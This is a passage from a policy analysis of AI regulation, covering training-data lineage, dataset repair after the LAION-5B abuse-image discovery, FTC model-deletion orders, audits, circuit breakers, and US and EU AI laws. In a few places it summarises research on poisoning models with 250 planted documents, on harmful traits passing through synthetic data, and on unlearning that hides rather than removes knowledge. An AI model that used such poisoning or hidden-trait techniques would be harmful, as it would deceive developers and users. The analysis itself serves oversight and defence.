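| Article 10 of the EU AI Act | Origin and preparation of each system's datasets | Authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | For one system at a time |
| EU public summary | Large public datasets, top domains and general descriptions | Everyone | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Only if the dataset or domain is large enough to be named |
| California's AB 2013 | Twelve general topics | Everyone | None of its own; probably the Unfair Competition Law | Only if the developer names the dataset |
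| China's Interim Measures | Source, scale, type and labelling rules | Regulators | Penalties under other laws; possible suspension | Depends on what regulators request |
| China's training-data standard | A source label on every sample | The developer and its assessors | None of its own | Only if the developer also links the samples to its models |

### What happened when banks had to do this

Banks have tried to meet a similar demand for more than a decade. The financial crisis that began in 2007 showed that their computer systems could not give managers a clear view of the risks. When a large borrower is about to fail, for example, a bank needs to add up its loans, bonds and other contracts with that company across all the bank's subsidiaries, quickly enough to act. If the subsidiaries use different names for the same company, or someone copies figures between spreadsheets by hand, the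 total may be wrong and the bank may be unable to find the error.

In January 2013 the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, published principles known as BCBS 239. They require banks to produce accurate, complete and timely figures on their risks, including in a crisis, and to adapt their reports when circumstances change. They also cover the boards that oversee those figures and the computer systems that produce them. Banks use data lineage to trace a figure in a report back through each calculation to the original transactions.

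The largest banks had until January 2016 to comply, but only one fully did, according to A-Team Insight's *BCBS says bank compliance with risk aggregation principles is unsatisfactory*. *Regulators bristle at slow progress on BCBS 239* reports that the number had risen to three in the next assessment. However, the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* found no fully compliant banks at the end of 2018, and its 2023 report of the same title found two out of 31 by June 2022.

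These figures make the banks look worse than they were. A bank counted as fully compliant only if it fully satisfied every principle, and most were at least "largely compliant" with most of them. Ratings had generally improved since 2017, and some of the later declines may reflect stricter inspections. The principles also cover much more than lineage, so a bank could fall short because its reports were late or unclear.

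The Basel Committee found that several banks still lacked complete data lineage and a common set of definitions, which made errors harder to detect. Many had old, disconnected computer systems and relied on manual work. Their projects to fix this often had too little money and attention from the board. Some banks considered themselves fully compliant while they were still partway through repairs that would take years.

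Supervisors mostly sent follow-up letters or required independent reviews, and rarely restricted a bank's business or its payments to shareholders. The Basel Committee now recommends tougher measures for banks that make too little progress. An AI law with large maximum fines could have the same weakness if regulators never impose them.

AI developers have some advantages over banks. Most are much younger and have fewer old systems to connect, and their training software can write many of the records automatically. But a bank usually knows which customer or trade produced a figure, while an AI developer may have copied billions of items from strangers. If it did not record their sources at the time, it may be unable to recover them, even if a later law requires it to.

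Some supervisors also use "fire drills", in which a bank has to produce risk figures for a simulated crisis. AI regulators could test lineage similarly, by naming a dataset without warning and giving the developer a day to list every model that used it. An auditor could then check the list against the training logs, which would reveal gaps in the lineage records that a well-written summary could hide.

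## What lineage records can and cannot show

A regulator with good lineage records can, in principle, find the source of a fault, trace it to every affected model, and have the fault removed. The discovery of child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B tested all three steps.

### Repairing LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to images, with captions, which the non-profit LAION published for anyone to use. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched the dataset by matching images against hashes of known abuse material and using classifiers to find new candidates. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, the search found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside bodies confirmed 1,008.

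LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and published a cleaned version the following August. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied most of the 16.2 million hashes of known illegal material it used (LAION, 2024). LAION compared these with hashes of its own images and removed 2,236 matching links, without anyone there having to open an illegal image. It could do this only because it had hashed its images in March 2023 to stop people from slipping false samples into the dataset.

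Anyone who had built a smaller dataset from LAION-5B could clean that dataset too, by deleting every link missing from the new version. LAION had also removed tens of millions of other links, so comparing the two versions did not reveal which links led to abuse.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But the figure covers only material LAION's partners already knew about. A new image would not be on their lists, and an ordinary cryptographic hash would not match a resized copy of a known image.

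The models were harder to fix than the data. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the repair but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". An older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion had stayed on Hugging Face for eight months after the discovery. Runway removed it the day before LAION announced the repair, and described this as the planned retirement of an unmaintained model. People knew which model to withdraw but could not recall the copies, and a case study from Partnership on AI (2024) reported that offenders still preferred models based on that version.

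Tracing who has relied on a dataset is much slower without lineage records. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes nearly 680 known or suspected abusive images of minors in NudeNet, a dataset that researchers use to build nudity detectors. To find out who had relied on it, the centre had to search academic papers. It found more than 250 that cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it reviewed, 13 had used the dataset's images and 29 had used the classifier.

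### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models as well as the data behind them. It alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had used customers' photos for facial recognition without proper consent and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. According to World Privacy Forum, Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

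The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric information. The FTC therefore did not have to prove that any particular photo had changed the model's behaviour. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The FTC could demand further reports and records, but the order did not require anyone outside the company to check that the models were gone.

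Everalbum later renamed itself Paravision. In the one sentence about the deletion in its 2022 compliance report, Paravision says it submitted the required statements on time. The report does not describe how the company found the affected models or their backups.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition in its shops, also covers copies held by others. It gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the images and any models derived from them. Rite Aid also had to identify outside recipients, except government bodies, tell them to delete their copies, and pass their replies to the FTC. Here too, the evidence of the company's own deletion was a sworn statement. The order requires independent assessments, according to an FTC announcement, but these cover the company's information security programme.

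The FTC can hardly avoid relying on a company's word that no copy of a file exists, because proving it would mean searching every server, backup and laptop. The threat of prosecution discourages lying, but an honest executive may not know that an engineer kept a spare copy. Lineage records made before the investigation would at least give the FTC a list of models to ask about.

### How good existing records are

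The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, tested how well public records describe popular datasets. The group traced 1,858 text datasets that developers use for fine-tuning and compared the licences the datasets' creators had chosen with those shown on three websites (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023).

| Website | No licence specified | Licence shown as too permissive |
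|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |

Contributors often mistook a project's code licence for its data licence. The researchers' search reduced the share of datasets without a specified licence to 30%. Some creators may never have chosen a licence, so the gaps may not all be record-keeping errors.

A dataset's licence can also omit restrictions on the material inside it. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, found that fewer than 33% of the datasets they audited had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content carried non-commercial restrictions. A developer who checked only the datasets' licences would miss most of these restrictions.

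Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 96.5% of datasets labelled with one of three common permissive licences lacked the full licence text. Checking for the full text is a stricter test than checking for a label, so the figure does not show that records have got worse since 2023.

More importantly for tracing faults, the researchers could link only 39,942 (26%) of the 152,246 Hugging Face models they started with to a dataset they could identify. Nearly all the models in that starting set had at least one "like". A regulator using the same public information could not begin a forward search for the other three quarters. Developers may have better private records, but outsiders cannot rely on that.

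### Web data with no known origin

A web address shows where a developer found a file, but not who made it or whether the people in it consented. Sometimes a developer cannot even supply the address.

In 2025 Amazon scanned public web data before training its models and reported about 1.1 million suspected abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (The Star, January 2026) reported that officials had complained that Amazon did not say where the material came from, which could stop police from finding offenders and protecting victims. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) said the reports "contained no actionable information".

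In a letter to the US Senate in April, Amazon (2026) said that human reviewers had since found 99.6% of the reports to be false alarms. The reviewers confirmed 4,376 reports, and Amazon supplied web addresses for these "where available". Amazon had removed all the flagged files before training, so a missing address did not mean that the images had entered a model, but investigators still needed the addresses.

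### Data written by other models

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. This synthetic data has no original web page, so its lineage includes the model that produced it and that model's training data. It can also carry legal restrictions. Mahari and colleagues cite WizardCoder, which its developers licensed for commercial use. Its training data came from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using their output to build competitors.

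Synthetic data can also pass on traits that nobody can see in it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain number sequence, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The rate at which the student named owls as its favourite animal rose from 12% to over 60%. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models.

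An inspector reading the numbers would find nothing wrong with them. The best warning would be a lineage record that named the teacher model and gave the base models of both teacher and student.

Even without records, outsiders can sometimes tell that one model was derived from another. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that checks whether a suspect model's answers match those of a possible parent more often than unrelated models' answers do. On more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of all derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. This is good enough to start an inquiry, but a regulator that ordered deletions on this evidence alone would sometimes make an innocent company delete its model. The test also needs access to the suspected parent, so it cannot be run if the developer has obeyed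 an order to delete that model.

Good records can make such tests much stronger. Language models tend to memorize text seen late in training slightly better than text seen early. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check whether a suspect model's memorization follows the order of a developer's training data. If that order was random, an independently trained model should show no such pattern. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the chance of so strong a match arising by coincidence was around one in 100 million or lower. A developer can use this test only if it has kept a record of the order.

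### Whether the data caused the fault

Knowing that a developer used a dataset does not show that the dataset caused a particular behaviour. According to Partnership on AI, the older Stable Diffusion model was so risky because it had trained on abuse images, and also because it had trained on sexual images of adults and innocent pictures of children, which it could combine. The Stanford report, quoted in The Blaze, said the abuse images probably still had some influence, though perhaps not a drastic one. Removing every abuse image might therefore have left much of the danger in place.

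The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect data and compare the two versions. Even this can mislead if two datasets teach the model the same dangerous fact, because removing either one alone changes nothing, so each looks harmless. The developer would have to remove both, and with many overlapping sources there are too many combinations to try.

Data attribution methods estimate the effect of training data without retraining the model. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2025) did this for a model with 8 billion parameters and more than 160 billion tokens of text. Their method was better than a simple text search at finding passages that influenced the model's answers, but the text search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. An investigator who looks for the most obvious source may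 therefore blame the wrong one.

A dataset's size is a poor guide to its influence. In an experiment by Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025), 250 planted documents were enough to install a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes, even though the larger ones had trained on far more clean text. The EU's public summary names only the largest sources, and this result makes that limitation more serious.

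To stop a company from profiting from photos it had no right to use, regulators need to show only that the company used them, as in the Everalbum order, not that the photos caused a fault in the model. But making a model safe requires finding the data that caused the fault, because deleting the wrong data leaves the fault in place.

### Removing what a model has learned

Deleting a file from a dataset does not change a model that has already trained on it. The reliable remedy is to retrain without the file, which for a frontier model could mean repeating a very expensive training run. A developer that kept earlier versions of the weights could restart from the last one saved before the model trained on the file. If that version was saved 80% of the way through, the developer would have to repeat only the last fifth of the run, but if it had mixed the file's data in from the beginning, it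 would have to start again.

Unlearning methods try to avoid this by adjusting the finished weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the data. They often hide knowledge without removing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. When the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%.

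A regulator that accepts unlearning as a repair should therefore retest the model after compressing it and after some further training. An order to delete the whole model is cruder but easier to define. It suits a small facial recognition model better than a general-purpose one that hospitals and thousands of other customers rely on.

### Secrecy, cost and lawsuits

Developers object that their choice of data is a trade secret, and xAI is making this argument against California's disclosure law. Confidential filing would address much of the objection, but a database of every leading developer's sources would be an attractive target for thieves.

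Small developers also worry about the cost, because tracing the origins of other people's data is slow. The Data Provenance Initiative had volunteers read about 500 academic papers to identify original sources. At one hour each, tracing its 1,858 datasets would take one person about a year. A start-up should not have to repeat work that others have published. Lawmakers could require it to record the exact version of each dataset it downloads, and leave the research into origins to whoever publishes the dataset.

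Tiered duties would help, but revenue is a poor basis for the tiers. A revenue threshold like the $500 million in Illinois's audit law would have exempted LAION, a non-profit with limited resources that publishes one of the most widely used image datasets. A rule based on how many people download or build on a dataset would work better, though a volunteer project that suddenly became popular would need time and perhaps money to comply.

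Legal exposure is the hardest objection to answer. Mahari and colleagues say that greater copyright scrutiny has discouraged developers from disclosing their sources. Confidential filing may keep records from the public, but a court can still order a company to hand them over in a lawsuit. Jewitt and colleagues point out that records can also protect developers by showing that they had permission. A company that did not have permission doesn't get this benefit, so it has good reason to keep no records if they are optional. This is an argument for making them compulsory.

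An independent custodian could reduce some of these risks. The developer would deposit sealed, dated records during training, and the custodian would open them only under agreed conditions. If a dataset proved faulty, a regulator could send its hashes to the custodian and receive a list of the models trained on it, without seeing the developer's other sources. LAION repaired its dataset in a similar way, by checking it against the child-protection groups' lists without looking at the images.

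The FTC could also check a company's sworn statement against the custodian's records, which the company could not quietly change after depositing them. The company could still omit a dataset from the original deposit. To catch that, auditors would have to compare a sample of the deposits with the company's training logs.

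## Whether to start with these instruments or a comprehensive law

A legislature can put audits, stop rules and lineage records into a comprehensive AI law, or pass them first and decide later whether to pass a broader law. One argument for passing them first is that regulators know too little about advanced AI to write detailed rules on how companies must build and use it, and these tools would give them the missing knowledge. Another is that legislatures can enact the tools sooner than a comprehensive law and correct them more easily. A third is that, in the meantime, circuit breakers and stop orders limit the damage when prevention fails.

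No single author makes the whole argument. Its parts come from writers with different aims, and some parts hold up much better than others.

### What regulators need to know

Outsiders know little about how companies develop advanced models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas", including where developers get their data, how they test models before release and what happens once people use them. Governor Newsom requested the report after vetoing SB 1047. The report recommends "evidence-generating policy", or rules designed partly to show what later rules should require.

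In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend that governments collect information and acquire flexible powers now, while avoiding heavy restrictions. They reason that experts disagree about when AI might transform society, what form the change will take and which risks it will bring. A government that legislates too early may lock in bad rules, but one that waits until the risks are obvious may have no time left to hire experts and build an agency. The paper's recommendations include disclosure, whistleblower protection and testing before release, which are closer to audits than to circuit breakers or data lineage rules.

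But lawmakers can forbid some things without knowing much about how a model works. In July 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make nude images of real people without their consent, effective in December, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The EU did not need an audit to establish that these systems do harm. *Against AI Half Measures* calls for bans on the most dangerous designs and uses, and argues that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails skip the question of whether some systems should exist.

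A law can also set a general duty and leave the details to the courts. SB 1047 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Drivers have a similar duty of care, although no statute lists every way to drive carelessly. The duty is harder to apply to AI because judges have seen many car crashes but no AI catastrophes. To decide what was reasonable, a court would want to know which tests other developers run and which safeguards work. Until a court ruled, companies would have to guess. Audits could supply some of that evidence, so a general duty and an audit requirement work well together.

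Lack of knowledge is therefore a good reason to delay detailed technical rules, but not to delay banning a known harm or to do nothing in the meantime. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), warns that early measures might prove unnecessary, but that a sudden leap in AI's abilities could make later ones impossible.

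### Audits without a standard

Auditors need a standard to judge a company against, so if nobody knows what safe development requires, an audit law seems to depend on knowledge that the audits are supposed to produce. In 2023 a U.S. Commerce Department agency asked the public whether AI accountability practices could have a meaningful effect without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds. *Against AI Half Measures* argues that they could not, because the standards and thresholds are what give companies a reason to change their behaviour.

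Illinois avoids the problem by having auditors check each company against its own safety framework. Regulators can still learn from these audits. If five developers all promise to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, the audits might show that one asks the model 50 multiple-choice questions while another has virologists work with it for six weeks. A regulator could not tell from this how much testing is enough, but it would learn what is feasible and could begin by requiring the weakest developer to match the middle of the group.

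This only works if somebody reads all five reports. The Illinois Act does not entitle the state to unredacted copies, so the useful comparisons might be blacked out in the versions officials see. Lawmakers could fix this with one clause. They would also need to set a date for turning the findings into standards, because a company that writes its own criteria has little reason to ask for stricter ones.

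The other tools produce less knowledge on their own. Lineage records are mostly useful once somebody has found a fault. Regulators learn nothing from a circuit breaker that trips and resets unless the company has to report why it tripped. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harmful events after release, like those in other industries, and a law on circuit breakers would need a similar system.

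### Late standards in Europe, repeal in Colorado

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that a general-purpose system of AI governance is unlikely to work at present, because people use AI for too many things and new abilities soon spread to small developers whom the state can hardly observe. Ball would start with frontier developers, who are few enough that officials can follow their work without a large increase in staff.

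However, comprehensive laws have not been slower to pass than narrower ones. The EU and Colorado both enacted theirs in 2024, two years before Illinois required its first audit. The AI Kill Switch Act, which concerns a single tool, has not left its first committee. The broad laws ran into trouble later, when their duties were supposed to begin.

| Law | Enacted | Main duties first due | What happened |
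|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | 2024 | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Colorado's 2024 act | May 2024 | February 2026 | Postponed to June 2026, then repealed |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | In force |
| Illinois audit duty | July 2026 | 2028 | Not yet due |

The EU's postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before companies would have had to comply. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the technical standards and the national arrangements for supervising and assessing high-risk systems were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission had also missed two deadlines for publishing guidance on which systems count as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. Companies could not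 be sure whether the rules covered their products or how to show that they met them.

The law firm Steptoe points out that the Act's prohibitions and its duties for general-purpose models stayed in force while other parts were delayed. This supports starting with rules that companies can follow before technical standards are finished.

It supports starting with audits and stop rules in particular less strongly, because the postponed duties include many of the same tools: record-keeping, data governance, the "stop" button and outside assessment of some systems. Moving them into separate laws would not have produced the missing standards or assessors sooner. A stand-alone audit law can take effect earlier if it lets companies choose their own criteria, as Illinois does, but then the audits are less demanding.

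Colorado's 2024 AI act never took effect. It required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and its supporters called it the country's first comprehensive AI law. When Governor Jared Polis signed it, he worried that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation. In April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Sponsors introduced a replacement on 1 May, which passed its final votes by 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

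The replacement law no longer requires impact assessments, in which companies examine the likely effects of their own systems. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the retreat to fears of overregulation, which also lay behind the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to postpone its own rules. From January 2027, developers will have to tell the companies that use their systems each system's purpose, the categories of data used to train it and its known limitations. Developers and these companies will both have to keep records for at least three years. If a system helps to turn someone down, that person can ask for a human to review the decision.

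Colorado lawmakers cut the number of duties in the law, keeping some record-keeping but dropping its closest equivalent to an audit. They kept its broad scope, which still covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and government services. A narrower law might still have faced a lawsuit, since California's training-data law, which concerns only disclosure, is also being challenged in court.

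### California's path from SB 1047 to SB 53

California comes closest to a fair test, because the same legislature passed a demanding bill and then a lighter one on the same subject. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the demanding one, covered only models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, along with some versions built from them, so it was not comprehensive in the European sense. But it contained many duties. Besides the release ban, yearly audits and shutdown capability, it would have set up a Board of Frontier Models and required operators of large computing clusters to check whether customers who bought enough computing power intended to train such a model.

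Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting and did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

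Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied in a California State Senate press release that the governor was criticizing the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also warned that the companies' voluntary commitments were unenforceable.

Newsom then commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. An early version passed the Senate 37 to 0. In July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee proposed adding independent audits, delayed until 2030 to give the small audit industry time to grow. The final law did not include the audits.

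| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 as the committee would have amended it (July 2025) | SB 53 as enacted (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Allowed, but the developer had to publish its reasoning | No ban |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | The developer had to disclose whether it could | Not required |
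| New board for frontier models | Yes | No | No |

SB 53 did little to address Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047, because it also focuses on the largest models. It differs from SB 1047 mainly in requiring less of developers. This suggests that lawmakers can pass a light law more easily than a demanding one, which is true but is a weak reason to choose the light one.

Events since then can be read in two ways. The hopeful reading is that each step helped make the next possible. California required disclosure in 2025, and on 9 September 2026 it enacted SB 813, its framework for independent verification, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Two months later Newsom recommended mandatory outside testing and an emergency shutdown power, which resemble parts of the bill he had vetoed.

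The less hopeful reading is that the veto delayed audits by at least two years. Under SB 1047, auditors would have started work in January 2026, whereas the first compulsory audits of frontier developers in any state are now due in 2028. The audits under SB 1047 might have been poor at first because of the shortage of auditors, but California would now have its first reports to learn from.

It is also doubtful that SB 53's disclosures changed legislators' minds. When Newsom signed SB 813, its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, pointed to that week's news about the dangers of powerful AI systems working with agents (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Alarming incidents may have influenced legislators more than companies' safety frameworks did. California's experience shows that a narrow law can pass where a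 demanding bundle failed, but it offers less evidence that legislators learned from the narrow law what to do next.

### What a faster stop is worth

The remaining benefit, limiting losses, does not depend on anyone learning anything. Its size depends on how long incidents last without a circuit breaker and how often the breaker trips unnecessarily. An example with invented figures shows how these two factors compare.

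Suppose an AI system that many banks use to process payments has two serious incidents a year. Each causes $5 million of damage an hour and lasts 10 hours before staff find the problem and stop it, so the yearly loss is 2 × 10 × $5 million, or $100 million. A circuit breaker that stopped each incident after two hours would reduce that loss to $20 million.

The breaker also trips five times a year when nothing is wrong. Each false stop lasts four hours and costs $3 million an hour in delayed payments, which adds 5 × 4 × $3 million, or $60 million. The total is $80 million, so the breaker saves $20 million a year before the cost of building and running it. (Staff would have to take the system down after a real incident with or without a breaker, so the example leaves out that downtime.)

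| Case | Real incidents | False stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breaker | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Breaker, five false stops of four hours | $20 million | $60 million | $80 million |
| Breaker, five false stops of two hours | $20 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| Breaker, seven false stops of four hours | $20 million | $84 million | $104 million |
| Breaker, five false stops of four hours, but all the damage happens in the first two hours | $100 million | $60 million | $160 million |

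Two more false stops a year turn the saving into a loss. If the system restarts in two hours instead of four, the saving rises from $20 million to $50 million, so a quick and safe restart procedure may be worth more than a better detector. The breaker also costs more than it saves when the system is more reliable. With one real incident a year instead of two, the loss would be $50 million without the breaker and $70 million with it.

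The developer may lose the revenue during false stops while outsiders suffer most of the damage from real incidents. It would then lose up to $60 million a year to save other people $80 million, so it would be unlikely to install the breaker voluntarily, even though the breaker would save more than it costs overall. This is a reason to require breakers by law, or to make developers pay for the harm they cause.

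The main limit of any stop rule, as the last row of the table shows, is that it can't prevent harm done before it triggers. If a model helps someone design a dangerous pathogen in an afternoon, switching it off that evening would be too late to stop them. Suppose the system also has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion catastrophe too fast for the breaker. The expected loss is $500 million a year, and the breaker does not reduce it. A check before release that lowered the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save an expected $50 million a year, more than double what the breaker saves.

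Supporters of starting small can reply that audits are checks of this kind and that a breaker used during testing may catch a dangerous model before anyone outside has access to it. But a bad audit helps only if someone acts on it. The example therefore supports circuit breakers for slow, damaging failures, which are common in the public record of AI incidents, and some way to delay a release when failures could be fast and irreversible.

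### Corrections, patches and regulatory debt

AI rules go out of date quickly. Ball's example is legal thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. Developers later found that further training after the main run could greatly improve a model's reasoning, and many thresholds would have missed the resulting models even though they were plainly at the frontier. A fixed threshold can also become too broad, because in a few years small companies will be building models that would be exceptional today. Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models.

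Winter and Bullock want regulators to be able to update legal definitions without waiting for a new statute. Bommasani and colleagues would let regulators change what a definition measures, for example by counting a model's users instead of computing operations. Lawmakers can write such a power into a narrow law or a comprehensive one. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update its definition of a covered model every year from 2027.

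Legislatures can also change broad laws quickly. The EU took about eight months from proposal to amendment, and Colorado took less than two weeks. The EU's amendment loosened its Act but also added the ban on non-consensual nude images. But both revisions came before companies had to follow the main duties. Once auditors earn their living from a rule and companies have built departments to comply with it, a legislature will find the rule harder to change. This applies to an audit law as much as to a comprehensive one, so either should include a review date.

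Separate laws can also add to the "regulatory debt" described in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). This debt builds up when a government deals with new technology through laws written for other industries and purposes. The term is based on "technical debt" in software, where hasty fixes make every later change harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary now, but call them "wholly incomplete". They want Congress to create an expert agency that would require safety testing and also deal with competition and the collection of personal data.

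Existing laws and bills already use different thresholds for frontier models and different deadlines for reporting incidents. Three more laws, each with its own definitions, forms and agency, would add to the confusion. Legislators could avoid much of this by using one definition of a frontier developer and one office to receive reports, which would take little effort if they did it at the start.

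A comprehensive law does not automatically prevent the problem, because it still has to fit with existing laws. The EU has had to create a procedure for cases where the AI Act duplicates existing rules on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, and has exempted machinery from the Act's direct application.

Narrow rules may also need a broader legal framework. FINRA, the model for Demis Hassabis's proposed AI standards body, enforces securities laws passed by Congress and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Ramzanali and Lenhart point out. A similar AI body would have no comparable law to enforce. If Congress created only the auditors, it would still have to decide what they should require and who could punish a company that failed an audit.

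### Whether a first step becomes the last

Legislators have limited time, and a law with "AI safety" in its title may persuade them and the public that they have dealt with the problem. *Against AI Half Measures* says industry has used procedures such as audits and certifications to turn consumer protection into a box-ticking exercise. It warns that lawmakers who rely on these procedures alone offer "the illusion of protection" while harms continue. The essay recommends that they impose duties of loyalty and care on companies, set rules for product design and let injured people sue.

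This is hard to test, because nobody can observe the stronger law that a legislature would otherwise have passed. California, at least, kept going: less than a year after SB 53 took effect, the state had added SB 813 and Governor Newsom was proposing compulsory testing. Newsom had also raised the same worry about false security against SB 1047, so the risk is not unique to narrow laws. A long statute that nobody enforces could mislead the public even more than a narrow one.

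The essay criticizes half measures that stand alone, but accepts that audits and assessments are a necessary first step. A legislature could answer much of this criticism by passing an audit law together with a ban on the worst known uses.

Displacement becomes much more likely if a weak federal law overrides stronger state ones. In that case the first step would directly remove real limits, whatever the public believed about it. Brookings suggests giving the federal government sole authority over the risks from biological weapons and cyberattacks, and letting states keep their consumer protection, privacy and liability laws until Congress settles the remaining issues.

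### The burden on small companies

A compulsory audit costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than it costs a large one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the lowest assurance level costs $300,000 to $600,000. That is about 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 10% to 20% for a start-up that earns $3 million. If both had to pay, the rule would protect large developers from competition. Thierer (2025) argues in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* that conflicting state laws would be especially hard on start-ups, which cannot afford large legal departments, but gives no figures for the cost.

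Legislators usually respond by exempting small companies. The July 2025 amendments to SB 53 added a revenue threshold of $100 million for this reason. The EU has extended some of its relief for small businesses to somewhat larger ones, so that growing companies don't suddenly face the full burden. These exemptions protect competition, but they also exempt small companies that can build dangerous specialised models, which is the gap Newsom complained about.

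A cheaper duty could cover part of that gap. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model could record which model and data it used, and have a way to turn its product off, without hiring an auditor. Regulators could order an audit if the start-up's model showed a dangerous ability or if an incident gave them reason to worry. They would first have to learn of the problem, so even exempt companies should probably have to report serious incidents.

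### Licensing and the power to block a release

Some people consider audits and disclosure far too weak because the developer still decides whether to release the model. They argue that a developer with a worrying test result has a reason to release anyway, since it could lose customers to rivals that don't wait, while the risk falls on everybody. An audit that only informs the public doesn't change this incentive. A law that made all developers pass the same check before release would, because no developer would lose customers by being careful.

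The Brookings proposal would require a government licence for every frontier model. A developer would hire an approved independent auditor, who would apply standards from a neutral technical agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The standards would cover only cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. After the developer submitted the audit, the government would have a set time to object, as in American merger reviews, and the audit would count as approved if it did not.

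The deadline protects developers from a slow agency, but an understaffed one would approve models by default. If it could review two audits a month and received five, it would approve three without reading them. Regulators also still need to agree on a pass mark. Even strict review before release would miss unreleased models that companies use internally, such as the one involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

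Ball would reward developers for voluntary certification instead of requiring a licence. Government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that met a heightened standard of care, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. The competing bodies could try different methods, and government could withdraw authorisation from a lax one. But if developers could choose among them, they might pick the most lenient, much as X changed auditors after a critical report. People harmed by such misuse would also lose a chance of compensation.

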